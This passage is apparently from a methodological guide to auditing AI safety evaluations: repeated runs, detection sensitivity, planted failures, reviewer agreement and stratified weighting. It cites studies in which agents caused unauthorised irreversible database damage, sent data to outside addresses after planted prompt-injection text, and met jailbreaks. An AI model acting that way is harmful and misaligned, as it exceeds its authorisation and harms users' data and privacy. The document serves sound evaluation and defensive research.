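*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows that a single run can miss damage a model sometimes causes. Nine models carried out 20 customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company database. Each model attempted each task 8 to 32 times, for a total of 2,128 runs including development tests. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded damage, meaning an irreversible change the task did not authorise. No model caused damage on every run of any task.

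A single clean run was weak evidence. Across 13 model-task pairs that sometimes led to damage, one run would have been clean 80% of the time on average. Khurdi had held back some models to confirm the findings, and for five such pairs from those models the figure was 57.5%, although the study plan had called for at least eight. One of the most capable models, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs (15.6%) of a task that required it to stop when an approval was missing. At that rate, it takes 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once.

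Khurdi designed most of the tasks to cause damage on only some runs, so the results show that intermittent failures occur but not how common they are in ordinary use. All the runs also used the same simulated environment and randomness setting.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested four models on about 90 safety prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. It first scored the models on three runs per prompt, then ran the same prompts 20 to 100 times each, depending on the randomness setting. With three runs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 runs per prompt at the lowest randomness setting, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

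The paper attributes the contrast to the greater number of runs, but some other difference between the tests probably contributed, because extra runs make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. The short test gave half credit for answers that neither refused nor caused clear harm. Applying that rule to the labels from the longer test narrows the gap, but would still give Gemma a score of about 0.88. The evidence on individual prompts is firmer. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test. More runs give each prompt more chances to fail, so three clean runs are weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

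Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent records, because a prompt that causes one failure is more likely than average to cause another. Suppose a team can read 30 records and the overall failure rate is 2%. If every prompt causes a failure in 2% of its runs, the team has a 45% chance of seeing at least one failure, whether it reads one run each of 30 prompts or three runs each of ten. But if 2% of prompts cause a failure on every run and the others never do, the 30 prompts still give a 45% chance, while the ten prompts give only an 18% chance because their second and third runs repeat the result of the first.

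Real systems fall between these extremes. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike runs of the same prompt are, from 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different prompts to 1 if they are identical. Khurdi estimated it at 0.21 for damage across 100 pairs of models and tasks, and cites 0.48 for the scores in another agent benchmark, ClawsBench. With *R* runs per prompt and a correlation of *r*, a sample of *n* records estimates an average about as precisely as *n* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten prompts run three times each would give about the same precision as 21 independent records at a correlation of 0.21, and about 15 at 0.48. The stress-testing paper acknowledges that a temporary server fault can also make runs resemble each other, which would make the paper's error estimates too small.

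If new prompts cost nothing, one run of each is best for estimating an average. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a measure of how language models differ, and the algebra is the same for a failure rate. Write *B* for the variance between prompts, *W* for the variance between runs of one prompt, and *T* for the total number of runs:

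variance of the estimate = (*R* × *B* + *W*) / *T*

Raising *R* with *T* fixed can only increase the variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports an experiment in which making every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that first added test items and then varied the wording of the prompts.

Repeated runs of the same prompt become worthwhile when new prompts are expensive to create. For coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculates that a second run is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs are ideal when it costs about 88 times as much. These figures depend on how much results vary between runs, so they may not hold for safety prompts. An agent scenario with its own database and files could easily cost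 that much to build, but a reworded harmful request would not.

Reading a record takes a person the same time whether its prompt is new or repeated. The stress-testing paper estimates that running 225 prompts costs $0.06 per model with three runs of each prompt and $0.95 with 50, including an automatic judge. But 50 runs of each prompt produce 11,250 responses, which would take people more than 900 hours to read at five minutes each. Large numbers of repeats are therefore practical mainly when a program can check the outcome reliably, as in Khurdi's database comparison.

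Evaluators can also give some prompts more runs than others. *Position* (2025) proposes running each question a few times, then using Neyman allocation to give more of the remaining runs to questions whose results vary more. This can miss rare failures. If a task failed as often as Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage, three pilot runs would all be clean 60% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so the task would get no more runs.

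In the running example, the 1,000 records in each cell come from 1,000 different prompts, which works well for estimating how often the system fails across many requests. If the team is especially worried about one request, it should run that prompt many times. With 59 runs, it would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs. The team should keep those runs out of the control strata, because they provide almost no information about the other 999 prompts.

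## Checking that a failure would have been seen

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a record may be looking at good behaviour, or at a test that broke before the system had a chance to fail. Suppose that one disguised request in the running example would get harmful help from deployment B. Five things have to happen before that failure shows up in both the evaluation and the audit:

1. The disguised prompt reaches the model.
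2. The run finishes.
3. The parser extracts the whole answer.
4. The judge labels the answer a failure.
5. A reviewer who reads the record recognises the failure.

If any of the first four goes wrong, the evaluation's failure rate comes out too low. Reviewers can correct the judge's mistakes because they also read records the judge passed. If they have the raw output, they can also recover text the parser dropped. But if the prompt never arrived or the run stopped too soon, the record contains no failure for them to find.

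*Detection sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the evaluation or the reviewers would recognise. Small losses add up across steps, so if each of the first four steps lost one in ten of the failures that reached it, the evaluation would count only about 66% of real failures.

### Whether the input arrived

*Labels Are Not Endpoints* reports a test of whether tampered text could trick four small open models into misusing their tools, for example by sending a confidential note to an outside address. The researchers had planned to hide a collection of attack texts in material that the agents retrieved, but the software left that material empty, and the records still labelled the runs with the names of the attacks. Runs labelled with different defences also had identical prompts and outputs. Anyone who tabulated the labels could have concluded that the models resisted a wide range of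 attacks, when only two kinds of tampering had reached them, both in the text that described the tools.

The campaign also tested less than its 10,200 records suggest. They came from 180 distinct requests, which the software repeated between 11 and 162 times each. The models' randomness was switched off, so the repeats gave identical results. The 180 requests covered 15 tasks, each in three versions for four models. If an auditor had drawn 299 rows at random and found no failures, they could have used the detection formula to calculate a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if 1% of rows were failures, even though the sample could have covered at most 15 tasks.

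To check delivery, the team can compute a *hash* of the exact text sent to the model in each run. A hash is a short code that changes if any character of the text changes. The 1,000 prompts in a cell should give 1,000 different hashes, and no hash from an adversarial cell should match one from the plain cells.

The team needs to take the hash at the last point before the text enters the model. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, edited items from safety benchmarks to see whether the scores of two small models changed when they should. One edit relabeled the answer options. When the researchers compared edited and original prompts in an older part of their code, at most 1.8% matched. But the newer scoring code built its own prompts and ignored the edit. On two benchmarks, 100% of its edited prompts were identical to the originals, so a finding that the edit made no difference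 would have been meaningless.

### Unfinished runs and lost answers

Cutting a run short can make an agent look safer, because an agent stopped at step 50 cannot delete a database at step 60. Adeniji and colleagues measured how much cut-offs can matter, though in arithmetic tests, where stopping early made the model look worse. Nemotron 3 Ultra gave no answer in 128 of 1,000 runs, and 79 of those 128 had hit the step limit. It was correct in 83.1% of all runs but 95.3% of those that produced an answer.

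The software around a model can lose answers too. In the same study's chemistry task, the server sometimes passed on gpt-oss-20b's tool requests as ordinary text, so the tool never ran. The model's accuracy was 52% when those runs were counted as wrong and 97% when they were excluded. Li and colleagues' text-matching parser could extract only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the pipeline scored the rest as incorrect.

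A safety evaluation may count an unreadable or empty answer as safe. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, 84 of the 180 distinct requests produced output that was not a valid tool call, including all 45 requests to Mistral 7B. The paper reports invalid runs as a separate outcome rather than counting them as resistance.

For each cell, the team should report how many runs it planned, how many finished and how many answers the parser extracted. It should decide beforehand how many lost answers it will accept. Li and colleagues set the limit for text-matching parsers at 5%. A parser can also extract the wrong text without reporting an error, so someone should compare the raw and extracted text in a small random sample from each deployment.

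### What the judge can detect

Some judges cannot report a failure under certain conditions, whatever the system does. The original grading program in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* could record a successful attack only if the run carried a marker for tampered text. It counted the same behaviour in an untampered run as harmless, so the untampered comparison runs were bound to look safe. Switching off the marker without changing the recorded behaviour changed 31 "successful attack" labels.

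The safety team can run this test on its own judge by re-scoring stored adversarial records under the name "plain". The labels should stay the same. If the judge is a language model, some labels will change by chance, so the team should also re-score the records unaltered and compare how often labels change in each case.

A very good score can be a warning sign. In an early version of Li and colleagues' pipeline, Mistral 7B scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so a score that looked like near-perfect fairness meant the model had preferred the stereotype almost every time.

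Repairs can introduce new faults. While fixing other problems, Li and colleagues changed how they scored ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text. The new code looked for two label words among the model's 50 most likely next words and usually found neither. When that happened, it defaulted to the more common label, so edits to the wording appeared to have no effect. The researchers noticed only when they inspected the raw scores. They recommend inspecting these scores after every repair and adding a software test that fails if the fault returns.

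A judge can also work as designed and still miss the behaviour that matters. One detector in the study by Adeniji and colleagues counted an agent as checking a calculator's result only if the agent repeated the same calculation. A reviewer disagreed with the detector on 14 of 81 runs. In 12 of these, the detector counted a check that the reviewer did not accept, such as when an agent was stuck in a loop. In the other two, it missed a check because the agent explained why the result was wrong without recalculating it.

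The detector and the reviewer agreed on 83% of the 81 runs. A detector that always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%, because the reviewer found no checking in 75 of the runs. Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.29, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Auditing the Audit* sorts its faults into five classes: edits that never reach the scorer, faulty extraction of answers, scoring that departs from the benchmark's rules, miscalculated uncertainty, and a measure that does not fit the benchmark. The uncertainty was miscalculated because the calculation treated original and edited scores as unrelated, although they came from the same items. The mismatched measure arose with BBQ, a test of social bias, where one model's answers did not change when the researchers swapped demographic details. The model answered only 34% of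 the three-option questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so its unchanged answers do not establish that it was fair. The study covers two models and five benchmarks, so it shows that these faults occur but not how common they are.

The safety team also needs to record which checks it has made. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checks every benchmark for 15 types of fault and records each of the 120 results as "observed" or "not observed", even where the fault's effect could not be measured. The safety team could keep a similar table for its 12 cells and the first four steps, adding "not checked" as a third entry so that nobody mistakes a gap for a clean result.

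### Planted failures and known-good records

Reviewers overlook failures even when the software works. To measure how many they miss, the team needs records known to contain a failure, and these can be hard to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tests *scanners*, language models that read records of agent runs and look for flaws in the test, such as a broken tool or an answer left where the agent could find it. The paper estimates that measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes about 100 confirmed flaws. If one record in ten had a flaw, people would need to read about 1,000 records to find that many.

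The researchers saved effort by reading extra records that the scanners had flagged, but they still confirmed only 62 cases of leaked answers and 10 of broken tools. One scanner's sensitivity to broken tools was 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. Across the four types of flaw and two language models, sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93%.

A *planted failure* is a record with a known failure that the team inserts to see whether anyone notices. To test the software, the team can replace the model with a script that returns prepared harmful answers, and leave the parser and judge running as usual. It should do this for every deployment. In deployment C, an answer with harmful instructions after the web search would expose a parser that keeps only the text before the search. To test the reviewers, someone who is not reviewing adds prepared records to the sample.

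Suppose the reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted failures. Their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. If their true sensitivity were 56%, they would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or more, and if it were 94%, they would have about the same chance of catching 16 or fewer.

| Planted failures caught | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
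| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

The reviewers in the example could be missing from 6% to 44% of failures like the planted ones, and the more they miss, the less we can infer about the true failure rate from a clean sample.

That estimate applies to real failures only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot. Mohl and colleagues tried to create flawed records by giving agents access to the answers, but the agents often ignored the answers and did the task honestly, so the records rarely showed a flaw. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners almost always detected it, but real agents seldom announce this. The safety team should confirm that each planted record shows a failure, and include some subtle failures.

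People who share the judge's assumptions may write plants that repeat its mistakes. The faulty grader in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* passed all its software tests. The tests' example of a successful attack was a run with the marker and two tools in use, which repeated the grader's mistake. Someone who has not seen the list of known failure modes should therefore write some of the plants, and the team should report the results for those plants separately. If the reviewers caught all ten plants based on the list but only six of the ten written without it, the overall figure of 80% would hide the weakness.

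*Known-good records* contain no failures, so they show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Suppose the reviewers wrongly flag one of 20, a rate of 5%. If 2% of the 360 controls contain failures, or about seven, reviewers with 80% sensitivity would catch about six. They would also wrongly flag about 18 of the other 353, so three-quarters of the records they flagged would be false alarms. With only 20 known-good records, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.1% to 25%.

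False alarms can cluster in one part of an evaluation. On a customer-service benchmark, one of Mohl and colleagues' scanners flagged ordinary messages, such as a message giving the agent an order number, as leaks. The researchers had developed the scanners on benchmarks without that kind of conversation. Known-good records should therefore come from every deployment and condition, and some should look alarming but be harmless, such as a safe answer about a dangerous chemical.

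The system's failure rate excludes the planted and known-good records. Reading 40 of them takes each reviewer about three hours and 20 minutes.

### Controls that prove nothing

Some controls give the expected result even when the test is useless. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, discuss this problem for artificial datasets meant to stand in for confidential ones. Their audit estimates how far an analysis based on the artificial data differs in performance from one based on the real data. It approves the dataset only if that gap plus a margin for uncertainty is within a tolerance:

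estimated gap + margin ≤ tolerance

The audit includes a *negative control*, a dataset that it should reject. If the tolerance were 2 points and the sample so small that the margin was 3, the audit would reject every dataset, even one with no gap, so rejecting the negative control would show only that the sample was too small.

Opoku and Banahene therefore count a control as outside the tolerance only if its gap exceeds the tolerance even after subtracting the margin. When they applied this rule to their earlier audits, none of the five cases from the UCI collection of public datasets had a control that qualified. They also acknowledge that the design of their two main rounds of testing made the controls almost certain to give the expected results.

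Planted failures have the same weakness if careless reviewers would also catch them. Reviewers who flag every record will find all 20 plants, which is one reason to include known-good records. The team also needs enough plants to distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. If it requires reviewers to catch at least 16 of 20, those with a true sensitivity of 60% have a 5% chance of passing, compared with 96% for those with a sensitivity of 90%. If it uses only five plants and requires at least four, the 60% reviewers pass about a third of the time.

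*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* has a more informative control. The researchers cut real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play the user from there. Another model then judged which of two sessions seemed more real. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original sessions 43% of the time. These similar rates are only meaningful if the judge can recognise an artificial session. It picked sessions invented from scratch only 29% of the time, so it could detect at least that degree of artificiality.

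### How reviewers read the sample

The reviewers receive the marked records, controls, planted failures and known-good records mixed together in random order. They see the prompt, the raw output and any actions the system took, but not the stratum or the judge's label.

Reviewers who can see a detector's labels may confirm them without checking. In a first review by Adeniji and colleagues, one researcher could see the detectors' labels and, for 67 of 90 runs, confirmed them all in a single step. The reviewer and the software agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 67 of 67 cases, but all 67 came from those confirmations. The people who checked the scanners for Mohl and colleagues could also see the scanners' output. If this made them overlook flaws that the scanners had missed, the scanners' true sensitivity is lower than estimated.

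Two reviewers should read each record without discussing it. A second reading of the 660 records takes another 55 hours. A team that cannot spare the time could give the second reviewer a random part of the sample, chosen in advance.

Two reviewers are likely to miss the same difficult cases, so adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if their misses were unrelated. With unrelated misses, two reviewers who each catch 80% of failures would together catch 96%. Two of Mohl and colleagues' scanners caught 70% and 42% of leaked answers. Together they would have caught about 83% if their misses had been unrelated, but they caught 75%. Counting a flag from either scanner also produced more false alarms than either scanner did alone.

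Poor agreement between reviewers may mean that the question is unclear. The two annotators for Adeniji and colleagues also judged whether agents had checked their results in 40 randomly chosen runs. They agreed on 30, with a κ of 0.29, the same value as for the detector and the first reviewer. If people cannot agree on what counts as a failure, the team cannot measure anyone's sensitivity to it. The team needs to rewrite the definition and test it on new records.

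Reviewers who agree perfectly can still be wrong. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, two reviewers who could not see the condition, the model or earlier labels agreed on all 96 records they read, but they differed from the paper's written rules on four. They read only records the rules had accepted as valid, so they could not have found any the rules had wrongly rejected.

Reviewers also need the option to answer "cannot tell". When Adeniji and colleagues asked two annotators about 60 events, one gave a definite answer for 47 and the other for 55. Forcing an answer would have made their doubts look like findings. If the safety team's reviewers found three failures among the 360 controls and could not decide on nine more, the team would report that between 0.8% and 3.3% of the sampled controls contained failures.

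Before the review, the team decides how to settle disagreements between reviewers. For example, a third reviewer might read the record without seeing the first two verdicts, and the majority would decide. If there is no majority, the record stays unresolved. The team keeps all the original verdicts because it needs them to calculate agreement.

Borderline records are worth sampling separately. In the continuation audits, the judges for specific behaviours marked a positive verdict as a "tough call" if the agent's action was close to the limit of what the user had allowed. A team could use such marks to sample clear positives, borderline positives and negatives separately. Those judges marked only positive verdicts, so the team would also have to ask its judge to mark doubtful negatives, which may include many of the missed failures.

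### Describing before classifying

A checklist of known failure modes directs reviewers' attention to those modes. Suppose deployment C refuses a harmful request, but has already sent the user's private details to an outside website through its search tool. If all ten questions on the review form are about the text of the answer, a reviewer can correctly answer "no" to each one and pass the record.

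To avoid this, reviewers should first write a sentence or two about what the system did and what effect it had. They then decide whether this was a failure, and only after that look for a matching type on the list. The list should include "none of these".

A description also remains useful when people disagree about the category. One agent in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* looked up the weather as instructed and then, without authorisation, sent the result to an outside address. Under the paper's rules this was an attempted hijack, partly because no protected note had left the system, but the two reviewers called it a successful attack. Readers can learn what happened from the description whichever label is used, and another team could reclassify the event without rereading the record.

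Reading records in this way may reveal that a rule is too narrow. A human review led Adeniji and colleagues to broaden the rule used by the detector that had labelled many wrong calculator values "inconclusive". The detector had missed cases in which the agent used the correct value inside a longer calculation or mentioned it only in its text, and had overlooked four of 18 errors that a reviewer considered relevant to the final answer. The broader rule recognised all 18, but the researchers treat this result as an upper bound on its performance because they had used the same runs to improve it.

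If the safety team adds a failure type to its list partway through the review, the earlier records will have been searched less thoroughly than the later ones. Suppose it adds "private data sent to a website" after 200 of the 660 records. The reviewers should recheck those 200 for it, which would take each of them a little over three hours at one minute per record. The team should also plant a few failures of the new type among the remaining records, since the original 20 planted failures don't test whether the reviewers would recognise it.

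## Weighting the reviewed records back to the whole evaluation

In the running example, after settling their disagreements, the reviewers have found failures in 90 of the 300 high-risk records and 6 of the 360 controls. That makes 96 failures in 660 records, or 14.5%, but this is not the evaluation's failure rate. The safety team read half of the marked records and only about 3% of the unmarked ones, so marked records make up 45% of the sample but 5% of the evaluation.

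### The weighted estimate

To undo this imbalance, the team gives each reviewed record a *design weight*, the number of records in its stratum divided by the number reviewed in that stratum. A reviewed high-risk record stands for two records, and a reviewed control stands for almost 32.

| | High-risk | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 600 | 11,400 | 12,000 |
| Reviewed | 300 | 360 | 660 |
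| Failures found | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| Failure rate in the sample | 30% | 1.7% | |
| Design weight | 2 | 31.7 | |
| Estimated failures | 180 | 190 | 370 |

The estimated failure rate is 370 out of 12,000, or 3.1%. In general, write *N* for the number of records in the evaluation, *N*ₕ for the number in stratum *h*, *n*ₕ for the number reviewed there and *x*ₕ for the failures found. The estimate adds up the strata's failure rates, each multiplied by the stratum's share of the evaluation:

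estimated failure rate = sum over strata of (*N*ₕ / *N*) × (*x*ₕ / *n*ₕ)

Marked records fail 18 times as often as unmarked ones, so the risk rule works. But there are 19 times as many unmarked records, so they contain about half of all failures. If the company fixed every failure in the high-risk strata but no others, roughly 190 would remain.

The example treats the 24 strata as two large ones. This gives the same estimate because all 24 have the same size and the same number of reviews. If strata differ in either, each needs its own weight.

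*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tests this estimator on exam questions with known answers. The researchers divided GPT-5.5's answers into strata by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits at each of five sample sizes. The average estimate was very close to the true accuracy of 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when larger strata received more labels and 4.56 points when all strata received the same number.

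### Where the uncertainty comes from

Another random sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. The variance measures how much such estimates would differ:

variance = sum over strata of (*N*ₕ / *N*)² × (1 − *n*ₕ / *N*ₕ) × *s*ₕ² / *n*ₕ

Here *s*ₕ² is the variance among the reviewed records of stratum *h*. If a share *p* of them are failures, this variance equals *p*(1 − *p*) × *n*ₕ / (*n*ₕ − 1). The factor (1 − *n*ₕ / *N*ₕ) is the *finite-population correction*, which is needed because records the team has read are no longer uncertain. In the high-risk strata, where the team read half the records, the correction halves the sampling variance. In the control strata it is 0.97 and makes almost no difference. If the team read a whole stratum, the factor would be zero and that stratum would add no sampling error.

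- High-risk: 0.05² × 0.5 × 0.2107 / 300 ≈ 0.0000009
- Control: 0.95² × 0.968 × 0.0164 / 360 ≈ 0.0000399

The sum is about 0.0000408, and its square root is the standard error, 0.64 percentage points. The controls account for 98% of the variance. With another 300 reviews, the team could reduce the standard error to about 0.47 points by reading more controls, but only to 0.63 points by reading the rest of the marked records.

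The same imbalance applies to single labels. If a third reviewer overturned one of the 90 high-risk failures, the estimated total number of failures would fall by two. Overturning one of the six control failures would lower the total by almost 32 and the overall rate from 3.1% to 2.8%, so all six are worth rereading carefully, whatever their cell or failure type.

### What the team could say without controls

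Suppose the team had read all 600 marked records, found 180 failures and read no controls. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives bounds for this situation. The lowest possible rate treats every unread record as sound, and the highest treats every unread record as a failure:

lowest rate = failures found / *N*

highest rate = (failures found + unread records) / *N*

The failure rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 96.5%. This range is not a confidence interval, and reading more marked records cannot narrow it, because the team has already read them all.

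Reading 360 controls barely changes the bounds either. With 96 failures found and 11,340 records unread, the failure rate could still be anywhere from 0.8% to 95.3%. The controls are useful because the team chose them at random, so the unread records are very unlikely to differ greatly from them. If someone had picked the 360 by hand, the team would have only these bounds on the failure rate.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how much this matters. The benchmark has 500 coding problems in which a model has to fix or extend real software and is graded by automated tests. OpenAI audited 138 of them (27.6%), which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct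 solutions.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems. The flawed share of the benchmark is 16% if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound and 89% if they are all flawed. Both figures assume that the other 56 audited problems are sound, but OpenAI gives the 59.4% as a minimum.

The range narrows if we assume that problems o3 solved consistently are no more likely to be flawed than those it did not. The share of flawed problems in the whole evaluation is then at most about 59%. The assumption is plausible for tests that reject correct solutions, since o3's solutions passed. It is less plausible for tests that accept wrong solutions, because those would make a problem look easy and keep it out of the audit.

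OpenAI's choice of problems suited its question of whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limits or the benchmark's faults. To estimate the flawed share of the whole benchmark, OpenAI would also have needed a random sample of the other 362 problems. If engineers had read 60 of those and found six flawed, the estimate would be about 24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 31%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a later audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which an automated pipeline reviewed the dataset and flagged likely flaws. Screening the whole dataset avoids looking only at problems that models fail. But people would still need to read a random sample of the unflagged problems to estimate how many flaws the pipeline missed.

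### Two weighted audits

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) audited a safety judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and reported both weighted and unweighted results. They studied whether jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, work equally well on models that differ only in the random seeds of their training. The judge, WildGuard, labelled whether each response was a refusal. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from 15 models without seeing the judge's labels or the models' names.

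The sample was stratified by model, prompt source, warning signs such as an opening refusal phrase, and whether WildGuard agreed with a second judge. Disagreements made up 40% of the sample. WildGuard was right in about 40% of these cases, compared with more than 91% of the cases where the judges agreed. Its accuracy was therefore 75.8% in the raw sample but 88.0% after weighting to the whole evaluation, with a 95% interval from 85.3% to 90.5%.

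The choice between these figures determined whether the judge, WildGuard, passed. The researchers had decided to accept the judge if its accuracy was at least 85% overall and at least 75% on every model. If any model fell below 75%, they would relabel every response with a new judge. Their first version of the rule used unweighted accuracy, and WildGuard would have failed it overall and on six models. They switched to weighted accuracy before anyone had labelled a response, and WildGuard passed. If they had switched after seeing the results, readers would have had reason to distrust the decision, even though weighting was correct.

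Weighting also made some results fragile. For two of the 15 models, changing the most heavily weighted label would have lowered accuracy to below 75%. The weighted accuracy for one model was 78.2%, with an interval from 59.7% to 94.7%. An audit that is precise overall can therefore still provide little information about a single model or cell.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, used weights to estimate how much an automatic scorer missed, in a study of coding benchmarks rather than safety. The scorer looked for signs that a model had reproduced the accepted fix for a software bug. It counted an output as positive if the output contained an exact copy of a distinctive line from the fix. The researchers had 84 outputs from each of two models and read about half:

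| Group of outputs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4.1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Approximate matches only | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 15 highest overlaps among the rest | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 1 |
| Random sample of the remainder | 20 of 61 | 20 of 64 | 3.05 and 3.20 |

The researchers read every output in the first three groups, so these groups cause no bias even though they are not random samples. Each output in them represents only itself, while the 20 random outputs represent all the remaining outputs.

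For GPT-4.1, two reviewers agreed that three outputs reproduced the fix, and the scorer had caught one of them. The scorer's sensitivity was 33% without weighting and 19% with it. The weights imply that one of the two missed outputs came from the random group and so counts as 3.2 outputs, which gives 1 / (1 + 1 + 3.2) = 0.19. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scorer caught neither of the two outputs that reproduced the fix, and both of its exact matches were false alarms.

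The intervals are nearly useless because so few outputs were positive. Before weighting, they run from 0% to 84% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 1% to 91% for GPT-4.1. The reviewers could also see which group an output came from, which may have biased them towards the scorer's verdict. Yang, Qin and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on the scorer, and they left unresolved the questions it was meant to answer. They designed the sample to measure the scorer's sensitivity and did not use it to estimate how often models reproduce fixes.

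### Intervals when failures are rare

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 1.8% to 4.3% in the running example. This method assumes that the estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low, which is doubtful when it depends on six control failures.

The calculated standard error depends on the number of failures found, so if a sample happens to contain too few, the estimate is too low and the interval is too short. With 360 controls and a true control rate of 1.7%, the usual interval for that rate would miss it in about 7% of audits instead of 5%. In almost nine out of ten of those misses, the whole interval would lie below the true rate, making the system look safer than it is.

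The exact interval for the control rate, calculated in the same way as those for planted failures, is 0.6% to 3.6%. Holding the high-risk total at 180 gives an overall failure rate between about 2.1% and 4.9%. The share of failures outside the high-risk strata could be from 28% to 69%, so "about half" is a rough figure.

The usual method doesn't work for a single cell whose 30 controls contain no failures, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also gives a margin that is valid whatever the failure rates are, but for the whole example that margin is 6.8 points either way, which is too wide to be useful for a rate near 3%.

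Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, measured how often intervals miss the true value, for trends in online comments rather than failure rates. People had already labelled every comment, so the researchers could simulate audits that used only some of the labels and check each interval against the true value. With 250 labels, 95% intervals from PPI++, a method that uses a random sample of human labels to correct automatic ones, contained the true value 89.1% of the time on average and 54.6% in the worst case.

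Most of the poor results came from trends relating toxicity to the size of a conversation. Comments in small conversations have the most influence on these trends, but a small random sample contains few of them. The researchers' method, Threadsafe, samples influential comments more often and weights them to compensate. With the same number of labels, its intervals contained the true value at least 92% of the time for every trend tested.

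The worst of these figures do not apply to a plain failure rate, in which every record counts equally. But a safety team can create a similar problem by reading very few controls. If it read all 600 marked records and only 60 controls, each control would stand for 190 records. At a control failure rate of 1.7%, the 60 controls would contain no failures about 36% of the time. In that case, the team would report a failure rate of 1.5%, half the true rate, and calculate a standard error of zero.

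### When reviewers or judges make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the reviewers are right. If they catch a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flag a share *a* of sound records, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a correction that, applied to failures, is:

corrected rate = (observed rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

If the reviewers catch 80% of failures and raise no false alarms, the estimated failure rate rises from 3.1% to 3.9%. If they also wrongly flag 1% of sound records, it falls to 2.6%, because the estimate for the controls drops from 190 failures to 96 while the estimate for the high-risk strata rises only from 180 to 220. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, all six failures found in the controls could be mistakes. Twenty known-good records are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from zero, so rereading those six failures is a better safeguard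 than the formula.

Inconsistent reviewers also add uncertainty. In some simulations, Yue and Vance treated each label as the judgement of a person drawn at random from those who might have rated the comment. Intervals that ignored this variation contained the true value in as few as 78.4% of audits, compared with at least 92.6% for intervals that allowed for it.

Teams can correct a judge's labels in a similar way. In a second audit of 400 responses to adversarial prompts, Chang and colleagues found that WildGuard labeled 54.9% of responses as non-refusals, while people labeled 29.7% as non-refusals. People agreed with only 52.8% of the judge's non-refusal labels, and multiplying the judge's rate by this share gives 29.0%. The correction works here because the non-refusals the judge missed made up only 0.7% of all responses.

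Applying one correction to every cell can distort comparisons between them. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku tended to call comments toxic if they contained the word "you", which is more common deep in a conversation. Toxicity rose by 0.93 points with each level of reply according to Claude's labels, but fell by 0.12 according to human labels. The standard correction for overall error rates increased the false trend to 2.02 points per level. If the judge in the running example raised more false alarms on deployment C than on A, a shared correction could exaggerate the difference. Weighted human labels from each cell avoid this problem, but with 30 controls per cell they can reveal only large differences.

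### Records that share a prompt

The variance formula describes chance differences between samples from the same 12,000 records. It is valid even if some records share a prompt, as long as the team drew each record separately, but not if the team drew prompts and read every record for each one.

Suppose the team drew 120 unmarked prompts and read all three deployments' responses to each, again giving 360 controls. If the six failures came from two prompts that caused a failure in every deployment, the team would have found two failing prompts out of 120. Calculating from prompts instead of records would raise the standard error of the overall rate from 0.64 to 1.10 points.

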